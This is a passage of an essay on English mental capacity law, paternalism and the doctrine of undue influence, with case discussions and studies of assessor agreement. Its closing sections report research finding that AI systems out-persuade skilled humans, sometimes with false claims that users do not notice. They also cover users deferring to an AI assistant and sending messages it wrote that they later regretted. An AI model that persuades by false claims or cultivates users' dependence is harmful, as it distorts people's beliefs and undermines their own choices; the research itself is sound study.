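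Conly replies that the shopper cares more about her choice than a legislator does, but also faces more temptation. Someone buying a house she can't afford is imagining the parties she will give in it, and her legislator isn't. That is a fair answer about temptation, but a tobacco lobbyist can still influence a legislator who doesn't crave cigarettes if the legislator wants the lobbyist's support.

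In an earlier article, Whitman and Rizzo warned that biased lawmakers would go too far by small steps. People tend to favour what looks like the middle option, so each new restriction makes the next one seem moderate. A ban on smoking indoors leads to a ban in doorways, and then to one in parks. Conly says that all legislation carries this danger, and that we keep laws anyway because we are better off with them. But many paternalistic laws are not essential to a country in the way that laws against violence are, so the comparison does not settle how much risk to accept.

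*What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021) reports an experiment on how ordinary people use this kind of power. Some participants decided which payments others could choose from, including smaller, earlier sums and larger, later ones. They could give advice, but they often removed the impatient options instead, believing that this helped. They did so even when every payment lay in the future. In Ms Cole's case, that would mean taking away the £100 in 30 days as well as the £100 today, although present bias would not lead anyone to choose the £100 in 30 days. They behaved as if they wanted other people to live up to their own ideals, and did not mainly remove options that they wished they could resist themselves.

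Conly's four conditions are meant to prevent this, but her own examples may not avoid it. In *Against autonomy*, a review of Conly's book, Denbow (2014) notes that Conly defends smaller restaurant portions partly because they would help people meet the popular standard of attractiveness. Some people reject that standard. Denbow also thinks Conly blames individuals too much for what restaurants and banks encourage them to do. In Denbow's view, a limit on portions mainly restrains the restaurants, since a customer who wants more can order twice.

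Sunstein concludes that officials should usually let people opt out, so that people can protect themselves when officials make mistakes. If regulators are as fallible as everyone else, that is a strong reason to prefer a nudge to a ban, even when the ban would prevent more errors.

### Why a bias is not incapacity

A finding of incapacity takes a decision away from one person because of her impairment. Conly's argument concerns errors that nearly everyone makes, so it gives no reason to take authority from one adult and give it to another. If being too optimistic about one's own future were enough for a finding of incapacity, Mrs Hall, her daughter and the ward doctor might all lack capacity to decide where to live in old age.

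A general law can protect Mrs Hall without anyone questioning her mental capacity. If every gas cooker had to shut itself off when the flame went out, she would be safer, and so would her neighbours and the doctor. The libertarian writer Bill Glod opposes paternalism that applies to everyone, but he concedes that it has the advantage of binding the alleged experts too. He contrasts it with proposals to supervise the diets and medicines of people with low intelligence, which would create a class of adults whom others had declared unfit.

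Paternalistic laws do not always apply to everyone. In 2010 New York City asked the federal government for permission to stop people from buying sugary drinks with food stamps, the American benefit for groceries. Conly had doubts about this plan because soda is cheap enough to buy with other money, people enjoy it, and the rule could suggest that people on benefits don't deserve small pleasures. The request failed, but Nebraska and several other states introduced similar restrictions in January 2026. Supporters can describe these as conditions on public money. But legislators who vote for them can still drink what they like, so the argument that everyone is in the same position does not apply.

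### If the person overriding had no biases

A legislator with none of these biases would judge risks correctly and would not mistake the middle option for the best one. If she also knew enough about each person, she could tell who was merely impatient and who faced eviction, and would not need a rule that treated them alike. But Glaeser's worry about incentives would remain, because she could still serve a lobbyist's interests. Sugden's objection would remain too, because she could not discover preferences that people don't have.

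If legislators were unbiased, Conly would also lose part of her answer about respect. She could no longer say that her laws rank nobody because the people who make them share the weaknesses of the people who obey them. A ban on cigarettes would bind an unbiased legislator too, but it would not save her from any mistake. By passing it, she would be telling everyone else, truthfully, that she chooses better than they do. Conly could still reply that a true claim is not an insult, but people who believe in equal standing hold that acting on such a claim can wrong someone.

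This legislator could often explain the mistake instead, as the surgeon could with Mr Lowe when he refused a stoma. Many people who were wrong about a risk would then change their minds. Ms Cole might not, because she could understand the whole calculation and still take the £100. But on any of the thirty days beforehand, the legislator could ask her whether she wanted someone to stop her.

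## When the person who would decide also judges capacity

Legislators can ban cigarettes without judging whether any particular smoker can think for himself, but the doctor on Mrs Hall's ward must judge whether she has capacity. He already believes that she should move to a care home, and if he finds that she lacks capacity, he and his colleagues will make the decision.

The Mental Capacity Act doesn't specify who should assess capacity. Under the official code of practice, the assessor is expected to be whoever is directly concerned with the decision, so a carer judges whether Mrs Hall can choose when to have a bath, and a surgeon judges whether she can consent to an operation he proposes. This is practical, because no council could send an independent assessor every time a resident needed help getting dressed. But it means the person who proposes a course of action often also judges whether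 the other person has the capacity to refuse it.

### KK and the protection imperative

KK, the woman in 39 Essex Chambers' *CC v KK & STCC* (2012), was 82 and had Parkinson's disease, vascular dementia and paralysis down her left side. After her husband died, she settled in a rented bungalow. Between January and July 2011 she pressed her emergency lifeline 1,097 times, five or six times a day, and the council moved her back into a nursing home where she had stayed the year before. She went to court to leave. Every professional involved thought she lacked capacity to decide where to live, and an independent psychiatrist agreed.

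Mr Justice Baker heard from KK herself, which was unusual. suesspiciousminds' *an englishwoman's home is her castle (unless she is 82)*, a post on a law blog, reproduces much of what she told him. She was building a model village in the bungalow's bedroom. She knew she would need carers four times a day, called her use of the lifeline "silly" and said she had been nervous. When a lawyer asked what would happen if she fell, she answered, "If I die on the floor, I die on the floor."

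The professionals relied on the lifeline calls and on KK's failure to eat and drink enough. Baker thought that reminders, or a night sitter at first, might deal with the calls, and that other older people were fussy about food too. He took her remark about dying on the floor as evidence that she knew the risk and had weighed it. He also noticed that she had turned down some daily visits to the bungalow in bad weather, because the long path might be slippery and the wind might blow her wheelchair over, so she could evidently weigh her wish to be at home against a physical danger.

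Baker attributed the professionals' view partly to what lawyers now call the protection imperative. Another judge had described a "child protection imperative" in a 2007 case, meaning the need to protect a vulnerable child, which may influence the professionals who care for that child. Baker saw the same risk with vulnerable adults. People who feel responsible for KK's safety may be drawn towards the finding that would let them keep her safe. They may then make the importance *they* give to physical safety part of the test, and conclude that she cannot weigh the information because safety matters less to her than to them. He thought judges could make this mistake too, and he also warned them against the opposite one, letting sympathy for someone's wish to go home affect their view of her capacity.

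The council had also failed to work out what care KK could have in the bungalow, so the experts had in effect asked her to compare the nursing home with going home to little or no support. Baker held that she should have had full details of the help that might be available. Without them, nobody could fairly judge how well she weighed the options. He found that the council had not proved she lacked capacity, but by then KK had been living in the nursing home for about a year against her wishes.

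Baker may have overestimated her. The professionals knew how she behaved when alone at night, while he met her at an orderly hearing. People with some kinds of brain disease do much better when someone else sets the questions. He accepted that she might not fully understand why she kept ringing, but the calls were better evidence of the support she needed than of whether she could choose where to live.

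### Patients who say yes

If Mrs Hall had agreed to the care home, probably nobody would have assessed her capacity. Patients who refuse what their doctors recommend are much more likely to be tested than patients who accept. Den Hartogh discusses the objection that this asymmetry is already paternalistic, because only people who disagree with the doctor come under suspicion. He replies that the alternative is to examine everyone, which would be "paternalistic in the extreme". He thinks that people can take one another seriously as equals only if they start by presuming competence. Testing everyone would also produce many wrongful findings, as the earlier calculation of error rates showed.

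A third possibility is to look for the same signs of difficulty whichever answer the patient gives. If Mrs Hall cannot say why she is in hospital, that is as good a reason to assess her when she agrees to the care home as when she refuses it. Patients who show no such signs would not be assessed.

It would still mean more assessments, and some would seem pointless because the patient would get the same treatment anyway. But Mrs Hall might agree to go to the care home because she thinks it is a week's holiday. If staff accept her agreement as a valid decision, nobody has to ask what she would have wanted had she understood, or look for a less restrictive arrangement.

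Practice may have moved in this direction. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients* used the records of more than 17,000 inpatients at a mental health trust in South London and found that the proportion of patients found to lack capacity fell as the Act came into use. The paper suggests that staff had at first assessed mainly people who obviously lacked capacity and later assessed patients more routinely, although it could not examine why each assessment took place.

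### Incapacity that wards miss

On medical wards, staff seem to miss incapacity more often than they wrongly find it. Raymont and colleagues (2004) recruited 302 patients admitted consecutively to acute medical wards. They interviewed 159 of them, using the MacCAT-T, and judged that 50 lacked capacity. The clinical teams had identified only 12 of those 50.

*Overestimating patients' capacity* reports a later survey in which senior nurses judged that 21% of medical patients and 6% of surgical patients lacked capacity. These proportions were much lower than in studies that used stricter criteria, and the article concludes that the Act had not changed the situation significantly. Some of the difference may be because more people will fail a stricter interview.

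Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues (2009), in *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment in patients*, measured errors in both directions at a hospital in Lausanne. Of 195 consecutive patients, 38 were unconscious or so severely impaired that they plainly could not consent. A senior psychiatrist assessed the other 157, and the researchers compared his findings with those of experienced clinicians on the ward. The percentages they report correspond to these numbers:

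| Patients | Psychiatrist found incapacity | Psychiatrist found capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Ward clinicians found incapacity | 8 | 5 |
| Ward clinicians found capacity | 6 | 138 |

If the psychiatrist was right, the clinicians missed 6 of the 14 patients who lacked capacity. They misjudged only 5 of the 143 who had it, but those 5 were more than a third of the 13 patients whose decisions they would have overruled. A short questionnaire did worse, identifying 5 of the 14 and wrongly classing 12 patients with capacity as lacking it.

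The protection imperative can't be the main explanation for the missed cases, since it would make staff judge too many patients to lack capacity. More likely, staff didn't check these patients' capacity, because a confused patient who takes his tablets causes no trouble on a busy ward.

### When experts watch the same interview

The psychiatrist in Lausanne might have been wrong too. In *Consistency of physician judgments of capacity to consent in mild Alzheimers-disease*, Marson and colleagues (1997) tested whether experienced doctors agree about capacity. They filmed 16 healthy older people and 29 people with mild Alzheimer's disease answering a standard set of questions about consent to treatment. Five doctors from geriatric psychiatry, geriatric medicine and neurology watched each film separately, without knowing who had the disease, and judged whether the person was competent to consent.

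The doctors agreed 98% of the time about the healthy people but only 56% of the time about the patients. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so researchers also report kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If chance would produce 50% agreement and two assessors agree about 75% of patients, kappa is 0.5. For the patients with Alzheimer's disease, kappa was 0.14, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance. Seven of the ten possible pairs of doctors disagreed significantly.

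All five doctors saw the same answers, so a patient's good and bad days cannot explain the disagreement. The doctors were not treating these patients, so a wish to control them cannot explain it either. Removing the conflict of interest does not by itself make assessors reliable. But these were five doctors at one American university hospital, and many of the patients they judged were probably near the borderline. The doctors also could not ask a question again in simpler words.

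Agreement was higher in a second study, *Consistency of physicians' legal standard and personal judgments of competency* (2000), also by Marson and colleagues. Five doctors watched 21 people with Alzheimer's disease and 10 healthy people respond to two medical stories, one about a tumour and one about a heart condition. The doctors first judged each person by five legal standards, such as whether they could express a choice or give rational reasons for it, and then gave their own overall view. Their overall views of the patients agreed 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.48. The doctors agreed most often about whether a patient had expressed a choice (84%) and least often about whether the patient appreciated its consequences (67%).

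The researchers think the explicit standards helped, which is plausible, but 11 of the 21 patients had moderate rather than mild disease, and doctors may find it easier to agree about people who are more impaired.

Assessors have agreed more often when using structured interviews with other patients. In one study, two interviewers separately assessed 55 people with psychiatric illness, one to seven days apart, using the MacCAT-T as a guide. Kappa for their agreement was 0.82. In another study, of 40 patients, kappa averaged 0.76, and the patients the assessors disagreed about had capacity test scores between those of patients they agreed had capacity and those of patients they agreed lacked it. *Mental capacity in psychiatric patients*, a systematic review of 37 papers, also reports high agreement, although the papers used 29 different tools and defined capacity in different ways. According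 to *Performing capacity evaluations*, a guide for American psychiatrists, most evaluations rely on a clinical interview, so structured tools would be a change for many assessors.

However, assessors can agree perfectly and still all be wrong, for example if they use the same faulty interview. *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent* explains that researchers have to choose the score below which a person fails. They can base it on theory or on how healthy people perform, which makes it arbitrary, or they can use expert judgement as a provisional standard. No blood test or scan can show whether the experts are right.

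### One question that nobody asked

The suspected error was in the opposite direction in the case of BW, the autistic woman whose psychiatrist left out one consequence. Mrs Justice Lieven (2026) quotes the assessment at length in *London Borough of Camden v BW & Anor (Capacity Decisions; Reasons)*. Dr Sheehan had asked BW what might happen if she stopped her antipsychotic injections. BW wrote that she would get angry and sometimes hit people, which could lead to arrest and then "prison or mental hospital". She didn't want that, and she agreed that the drug made it less likely, but it had stopped her periods and she hoped to have a child. Dr Sheehan concluded that she could weigh all this and had capacity to decide.

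Dr Sheehan had not asked BW about losing her home. Her supported accommodation provider had said she would have to leave if she was aggressive to staff again, and she had a history of homelessness. He also thought that BW could decide whether staff should share information with her sister, who had fought for years to get her proper care. He had not explored BW's belief that she needed nothing like the care she was receiving. Judge Hilder, who heard the case first, rejected both conclusions and found that BW lacked capacity. Lieven dismissed the council's appeal.

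The council's lawyer argued that Hilder had known BW's case for so long that the protection imperative had influenced her. Lieven saw no sign that Hilder had confused an unwise decision with an inability to decide. She also rejected the lawyer's argument that the presumption of capacity requires a judge to give fuller reasons for finding that someone lacks it. Mental Capacity Law and Policy supports that rejection, because finding that someone *has* capacity can have consequences just as serious for that person. If Hilder had found that BW had capacity, BW might have stopped a treatment that helped her and lost her home.

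The assessors in KK's case and BW's both left out something important, but the omission helped only KK. The council had to prove that she lacked capacity, and the omission weakened the evidence for that. In BW's case it weakened the evidence that she had capacity, but it could not by itself show that she lacked it, since nobody knows what she would have said about losing her home, and she had already mentioned prison. Hilder therefore needed other evidence, which she took from earlier assessments and from BW's carers and sister. Sending someone back to ask BW the missing question was an obvious alternative, but her next injection was due and the hearing was urgent. Lieven's criticism of the assessment is more convincing than the conclusion that BW could not have passed a better one.

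### Possible remedies

One remedy is to have someone else assess capacity. The Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards already do this to some extent. In the case of CT, the man with a head injury, the hospital asked the council to authorise his confinement. The council's assessor found that he had capacity, so the council refused. But the independent psychiatrist in KK's case agreed with the professionals. An outsider who works from the same notes and has the same professional instincts may repeat the original mistake.

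More outsiders might be available if they didn't have to be doctors. *Project DECIDE II*, a trial of help with advance care planning for people with dementia, includes a plan to record dementia care managers as they assess capacity. Experienced physicians or psychotherapists will then judge capacity from the recordings. The results should show how closely the two groups agree, but not which is right when they differ.

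A person can also refuse to see an assessor. Karim and Hurst's *Presumption of capacity* discusses *Macpherson v Sunderland City Council* (2025), in which the Court of Protection reaffirmed that neither refusing an assessment nor behaving in a challenging way amounts to incapacity. The court gave limited weight to an expert who had worked only from documents.

Written reasons make mistakes easier to find. Lieven could see what Dr Sheehan had missed because Dr Sheehan's report set out his questions and BW's answers. But an assessor can write convincing reasons for a conclusion he reached before the interview, and those reasons may go into a file that nobody reads. A verbatim record of the questions and answers is more useful than a written explanation, because another person can judge the answers independently.

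Advocates can help a person put her case, but the ward would probably not have to involve one for Mrs Hall because she has a daughter to consult, even though the daughter wants her to go into the home. If the ward wrongly finds that Mrs Hall lacks capacity, she may have nobody on her side to challenge it. An advocate who arrived before the assessment could check that staff had told her what care she could have in her flat, the information KK needed.

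A court is the strongest check, but few people's cases reach one. KK's case was one of relatively few in which a judge has disagreed with a unanimous professional view, and 39 Essex Chambers thought the outcome might have been different if nobody had helped her to give evidence. In a 2026 case that 39 Essex Chambers describe, a Welsh health board had failed to consult a man's attorney (the person with legal power to decide for him) about life-sustaining treatment. His care changed only after the attorney, a very experienced solicitor, went to court, and most patients have no one with that experience to act for them.

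Going to court doesn't separate the two roles either. The judge who finds that someone lacks capacity usually also decides what is in that person's best interests. The hearing about BW was listed only to decide capacity, but Hilder also declared that the injections were in BW's best interests. The parties thought that hearing this would help BW accept the injections, and she did. A judge doesn't run a ward and must give public reasons but, as Baker said, can also feel the protection imperative.

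Some British social workers now use AI tools to transcribe interviews and draft documents. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found that social workers disagreed widely about how reliable these tools were. One described a summary that recorded signs of suicidal thoughts, which the client had never mentioned. In a capacity assessment, an invented remark like that could become evidence that the person lacks capacity. 39 Essex Chambers accept that AI transcription may have a place, but call it "profoundly problematic" to let AI complete a capacity assessment, even if a person checks the result.

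An AI tool that judged capacity would not need to free a bed or reassure relatives, but researchers would probably have only clinicians' opinions to check it against. A tool that perfectly matched one doctor's judgments of Marson's films of people with mild Alzheimer's disease would often have contradicted another's. Hospital records would also be poor training data because they contain many assessments of patients who refused treatment and few of patients who agreed. A tool trained on them could treat refusal itself as a sign of incapacity.

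## Undue influence and the dominant adviser

Mrs Hall could pass every part of the functional test and still make a decision that is not freely her own. Suppose she gives her flat to Mr Dunn, a neighbour who has handled her bills for years. She knows what the flat is worth and what she will have left to live on, but she has come to do whatever Mr Dunn suggests. She has capacity, so nobody can use the Mental Capacity Act to stop her. A court can still undo the gift if Mr Dunn obtained it by undue influence, which is pressure or abuse of trust that stops a capable person from deciding freely.

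If Mrs Hall lacked capacity, someone else would decide what happened to the flat. If Mr Dunn unduly influenced her, the court returns the flat to her and she decides again. She may give it back to him if she is free of his influence by then.

### Miss Allcard and the sisterhood

The leading case is *Allcard v Skinner* (1887). Allen (2022) describes how a priest introduced Miss Allcard, who was 26 and had a wealthy father, to an Anglican sisterhood in London. She joined, promised poverty and obedience, and from 1871 gave large sums of money and railway stock to the Mother Superior, Miss Skinner. In 1879 she left and became a Roman Catholic. Six years later she sued for the return of £10,171, which Allen estimates at roughly £1.3 million in 2020 money.

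Miss Allcard was clearly able to make decisions. The Spectator reported that the trial evidence showed her to be "unusually intelligent". The trial judge rejected her claim, mainly because she had understood the sisterhood's rules before she joined and had talked to her brother, a barrister.

The Court of Appeal looked at Miss Allcard's situation when she made the gifts. By then she had promised to obey Miss Skinner, and the rules did not let her seek outside advice without Miss Skinner's consent. The judges found that nobody had put improper pressure on her and that Miss Skinner had kept nothing for herself. They still held that Miss Allcard could have recovered what remained of her gifts if she had acted promptly after leaving. She lost because her delay had in effect confirmed the gifts.

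According to The Spectator's *Enthusiasm and its responsibilities*, Lord Justice Lindley based undue influence on the aim of saving people from "being victimised by other people", rather than from their own folly. This makes the doctrine compatible with a right to make unwise decisions. Lord Justice Bowen added that religious enthusiasts are free to give their property away, and that the law restricts only the person who receives it.

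"Victimised" is too strong a word for some of the cases, though. In the Court of Appeal in 2002, Sir Martin Nourse complained of "continuing misconceptions" about the doctrine and quoted one of the *Allcard* judges, who had said that the court can intervene even if the recipient did nothing wrong. Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others* summarises a later case in which a woman who had received a gift stressed that nobody had accused her of wrongdoing. She still lost, because the court acts as a matter of public policy to stop relationships of trust from working against the person who trusts.

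### How the burden of proof shifts

The modern rules come from the House of Lords' decision in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), which decided eight appeals together. In seven of them, a wife had mortgaged her share of the family home to secure her husband's debts or those of his company. When the bank tried to take the home, she said she had signed under his undue influence.

Lord Nicholls explained that courts ask how a person's intention to enter a transaction "was produced". Sometimes open pressure produces it. If Mr Dunn threatened to stop bringing Mrs Hall's shopping unless she signed, proof of the threat could be enough to establish undue influence. But she trusted him to look after her interests and he put his own first, so he may never have needed to threaten or even persuade her.

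There may be no witnesses to such an abuse of trust, so the law lets Mrs Hall prove it indirectly. She must show that she relied on Mr Dunn to manage her money, and that the gift "calls for explanation". The court may then infer undue influence unless he produces evidence against it. He might show that he had nursed her for ten years, that she had often said she wanted him to have the flat, and that she had arranged the gift while he was away. The judge weighs all the evidence at the end.

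In some relationships, including solicitor and client, doctor and patient, and parent and child, the law presumes influence and allows no evidence to the contrary. If Mr Dunn were Mrs Hall's solicitor, she would not have to prove that she trusted him. She would still need a transaction that called for explanation, because the law does not presume that he *abused* his influence. Without this requirement, as Lord Nicholls pointed out, the courts would have to treat every Christmas present from a child to a parent as suspect. A gift calls for explanation if friendship, charity or other ordinary motives cannot account for its size. The worse the transaction is for the person who made it, the more convincing the explanation has to be.

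A bad bargain therefore matters more here than in capacity law, since a judge may require Mr Dunn to explain the gift partly because of its size. Mrs Hall can still make a foolish gift, and it stands if she made it freely. But Mr Dunn may lose a gift that she wanted him to have if he cannot prove how she came to make it.

The wives' cases show why the relationship matters as well as the size of the loss. A wife who guarantees her husband's overdraft gets nothing directly in return, but the family may live on the income from his business, so she often has good reason to help. The law does not presume that husbands have influence over their wives, although a court will notice how easily a husband could take advantage of his wife's trust. The House of Lords allowed four of the seven wives' appeals.

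### What independent advice can cure

A solicitor can make sure that Mrs Hall understands what giving away her flat would mean. But Lord Nicholls warned that a person may fully understand a large gift and still be acting under someone else's influence. Whether the solicitor's advice had "an emancipating effect" depends on the facts. Lord Bingham similarly said that if banks followed the right procedures, there would be almost no risk that a husband had misled his wife about the facts, but some risk that he had coerced her would remain.

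Advice therefore helps more with ignorance than with domination. Miss Allcard's brother could tell her that she was giving away a fortune, but could not release her from her promise of obedience. Advice is more likely to free Mrs Hall from Mr Dunn's influence if the solicitor sees her alone, knows how much she depends on him, and asks who will do her shopping if she says no.

### Wills

English courts do not infer undue influence over a will the way they do for a gift. Whoever challenges the will has to prove coercion, even though the person who made it can no longer testify. One reason for the stricter rule is that people usually leave most of their property to those they trust most, so trust combined with a large legacy is not suspicious.

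The Law Commission concluded that this rule leaves vulnerable people open to financial abuse, in a report announced on 16 May 2025 (New Square Chambers, *Law Commission finally reports on Modernising Wills*, 2025). The Commission would let a court infer undue influence if the evidence gives reasonable grounds to suspect it, according to its *Recommendations to modernise wills law to promote testamentary freedom*. The Mental Capacity Act's test would also replace the older test of capacity to make a will, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain to overhaul 'Victorian-era' wills law*. Disappointed relatives could use the new rule on undue influence to attack a will that is merely eccentric, and much would depend on what judges accept as reasonable grounds.

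The report came with a draft bill, but only Parliament can change the law. Clarke Willmott's *Law Commission modernising wills* notes that the government initially welcomed the proposals and was due to respond in full by November 2025.

### Capable adults under someone's control

Undoing a gift does little for someone who still lives with the person dominating her. 39 Essex Chambers' *DL v A Local Authority & Others* describes the case of DL, a man who lived with his elderly parents. He allegedly was violent and abusive towards them, controlled who could visit, tried to make his father sign over the house, and pressed both parents to agree to his mother moving into a care home against her wishes. UK Human Rights Blog's *Vulnerable adults still protected by High Court's "great safety net"* (2012) gives his age as over 50 and his parents' ages as 90 and 85. DL disputed most of the allegations,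 but the courts assumed they were true to decide what the law would allow.

Both parents had capacity, so the Mental Capacity Act 2005 did not apply. The council asked the High Court to use its inherent jurisdiction, powers that judges developed and that do not depend on legislation. DL argued that the Act had replaced these powers for adults. The Court of Appeal disagreed in March 2012. It held that the powers survive as "the great safety net" for people the Act does not cover, according to Mental Health Law Online's *DL v A Local Authority* (2012).

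Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Inherent Jurisdiction Note* (2016) sets out the test of who counts as vulnerable, which comes from a 2005 judgment by Mr Justice Munby. The court may protect an adult who is, or is reasonably believed to be, under constraint, subject to coercion or undue influence, or for some other reason "disabled from making a free choice".

These words could cover many people. A mother of 90 may know exactly how her son behaves and still prefer to live with him. A judge who finds that preference hard to believe may conclude that it cannot be her own. The inherent jurisdiction has no written rule like section 1(4) to protect unwise decisions, so judges using it could in effect revive the outcome approach.

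Whether an order protects a person's freedom to decide depends largely on whom it restrains. Forbidding DL to threaten his parents or turn away their visitors leaves them freer to decide, even if they then decide to keep him at home, but moving his mother somewhere safe against her will replaces his control with the court's. Garden Court Chambers' *A Local Authority v BF* reports a 2018 decision by Lord Justice Baker, the judge who had found in KK's favour. He confirmed that a court can use this jurisdiction to deprive an adult with capacity of their liberty, at least as an interim measure in an emergency. That is hard to reconcile with Lindley's view that the law should not save people from their own folly, unless the order lasts only long enough to find out what the person wants when nobody is pressuring them.

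### How persuasive AI advisers are

The judges in these cases were considering the influence of husbands, sons and Mother Superiors. Many people now also take advice from AI systems, and researchers have begun to measure how much these systems influence them.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people in Britain. In three of them, each participant rated a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

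The human persuaders included fundraisers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of them later returned for about eight hours of coaching with the AI systems that had beaten them.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, compared with the unrelated chat (points) |
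|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited them to human speed and length, the AI systems did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more checkable factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had made things up.

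In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the unrelated chat, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the political experiments again five to ten months later, the shift produced by AI had fallen from about 13 points to 2, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Any effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months.

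These results do not show undue influence. The law allows ordinary persuasion, and the participants were talking to strangers whom they had no special reason to trust, with little at stake. The experiments provide little evidence of how such a system would compare with a trusted friend or family doctor. But they show that an AI adviser can be much better than a person at getting someone to agree, and that the people it advises often don't notice when its claims are false.

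### When users hand over their judgement

Trust is easier to see in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic. The team looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude classify the conversations and checked a sample of its classifications against human ratings.

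Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, the researchers calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

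Some users treated the assistant much as Miss Allcard had promised to treat her Mother Superior. They called it "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions and said it knew better than they did. Others sent relatives or partners messages it had written and then expressed regret, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations. They think the true figure is probably higher, because people may not return to the same conversation to express regret.

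Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more favourably than average, but gave lower ratings when they had come to regret what they did. A company that trained its assistant to please users in the short term might therefore unintentionally make the problem worse. However, a model that Anthropic used to score answers during training neither clearly encouraged nor discouraged such responses.

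A risk of distortion does not amount to domination. The researchers saw only single conversations, and a user who asks for a script may just be bad at writing messages. The study is better evidence that some people defer to AI systems in this way than of how many end up worse off.

### Capacity and AI companions

If Mrs Hall started to rely on a chatbot for company, a worried relative would probably question her capacity first. Bolwig (2026), in *When AI Becomes A Friend*, considers how the Mental Capacity Act would apply. She cites a survey of 2,028 people in the UK by the government's AI Security Institute, in which 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year and 4% did so daily.

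Courts have approaches to capacity to use the internet and capacity to decide about contact with other people, but neither fits an AI companion very well. Bolwig suggests that, depending on the case, the person may have to understand that the companion is not human, that it can produce affectionate words without feeling affection, that its answers may be wrong or shaped by its design, and that those answers may affect her other decisions. A person can understand all this and still be deeply attached to the companion, and a strong or unusual attachment does not show that she lacks capacity.

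Bolwig expects that the first cases may concern a decision made after talking to a chatbot, such as one to stop seeing relatives, transfer money or refuse treatment. She distinguishes people whom AI has merely influenced from people who cannot understand or weigh the limits of its output. Only the second group may lack capacity. Someone in the first group who followed a chatbot's advice exactly would have to rely on the law of undue influence or the inherent jurisdiction for protection.

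### Applying the doctrine to an AI adviser

Bolwig does not discuss how the doctrine of undue influence would apply to an AI adviser, so how a court would rule is open to argument. Suppose Mrs Hall talks to an AI companion every evening and trusts it more than anyone else. On its advice, she stops seeing her daughter, refuses a hip operation and gives most of her savings to a charity. She understands each decision.

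Mrs Hall would first have to identify the stronger party. A chatbot owns nothing that a court could order it to return. The company that runs it does, but she may not know the company's name, let alone trust it. *Etridge* offers a solution, because the wives in that case trusted their husbands while the banks benefited. A wife could resist the bank if it had notice of her husband's undue influence. By analogy, a court could hold a company responsible for profiting from a user's dependence on its product if the company knew of that dependence or had good reason to suspect it. The charity might have to return the money even if it had behaved well, since Miss Skinner's good works did not entitle her to keep Miss Allcard's gifts.

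Judges could go further and add relationships with AI companions to those in which the law presumes influence. The presumption would suit Mrs Hall's companion better than a chatbot someone uses to look up train times, so it would have to depend on how people use the system.

The gift to charity is large enough to call for explanation, but the other two decisions transfer nothing to anyone. The House of Lords confirmed that a person can prove undue influence without showing that the transaction harmed her. In practice, though, courts often suspect undue influence because someone has made an unexplained gain. An adviser that takes nothing does not arouse that suspicion, even if Mrs Hall does whatever it suggests.

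A court could look for other signs. If Mrs Hall had been close to her daughter all her life, a sudden break would call for explanation. The company may also gain indirectly if a lonelier customer spends more time with its product. Its records might even show that unusually many users cut off their families after similar conversations, which is evidence no court could have about a single Mother Superior. But people do fall out with their daughters for good reasons. A court that demanded an explanation for every surprising decision made after talking to an AI system would soon be judging whether the decisions were wise.

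If the company kept the conversations, it could produce better evidence than Miss Skinner had, because a judge could read how Mrs Hall's intention was produced. But the record might show only a long series of mostly accurate facts, patiently explained. That would look like good advice, and taking good advice is not undue influence, just as it is not undue influence when a patient agrees to what her doctor recommends. The doctrine does not clearly settle whether an adviser exerts undue influence by making fair arguments that are too numerous for the person being advised to check.

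The inherent jurisdiction could cover Mrs Hall's refusal of surgery and her break with her daughter, because Munby's test applies to anyone who cannot make a free choice and does not require a transaction. A judge might order the company to change how the companion talks to her. Taking the companion away would be more like moving DL's mother, since Mrs Hall has capacity and wants to keep it. If a judge treated daily emotional reliance as enough to make someone vulnerable, 4% of the people in Bolwig's survey figures could come under the jurisdiction.

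Independent advice might be the hardest part of the doctrine to preserve. Suppose an adviser gives bad advice in one case in 20. If Mrs Hall consults a second adviser who is wrong equally often but for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong in one case in 400. But if both advisers use the same AI system and make the same mistakes, they will both be wrong in one case in 20, and the second opinion adds nothing. Her solicitor, her doctor and her daughter might all consult that system before speaking to her. A system from another company would help only to the extent that its errors were different.

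A person who uses no AI would be more independent but might be less persuasive. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, even coached champions changed fewer minds than the AI systems. A solicitor who gives correct advice could therefore still fail to persuade a client whose AI companion disagrees.

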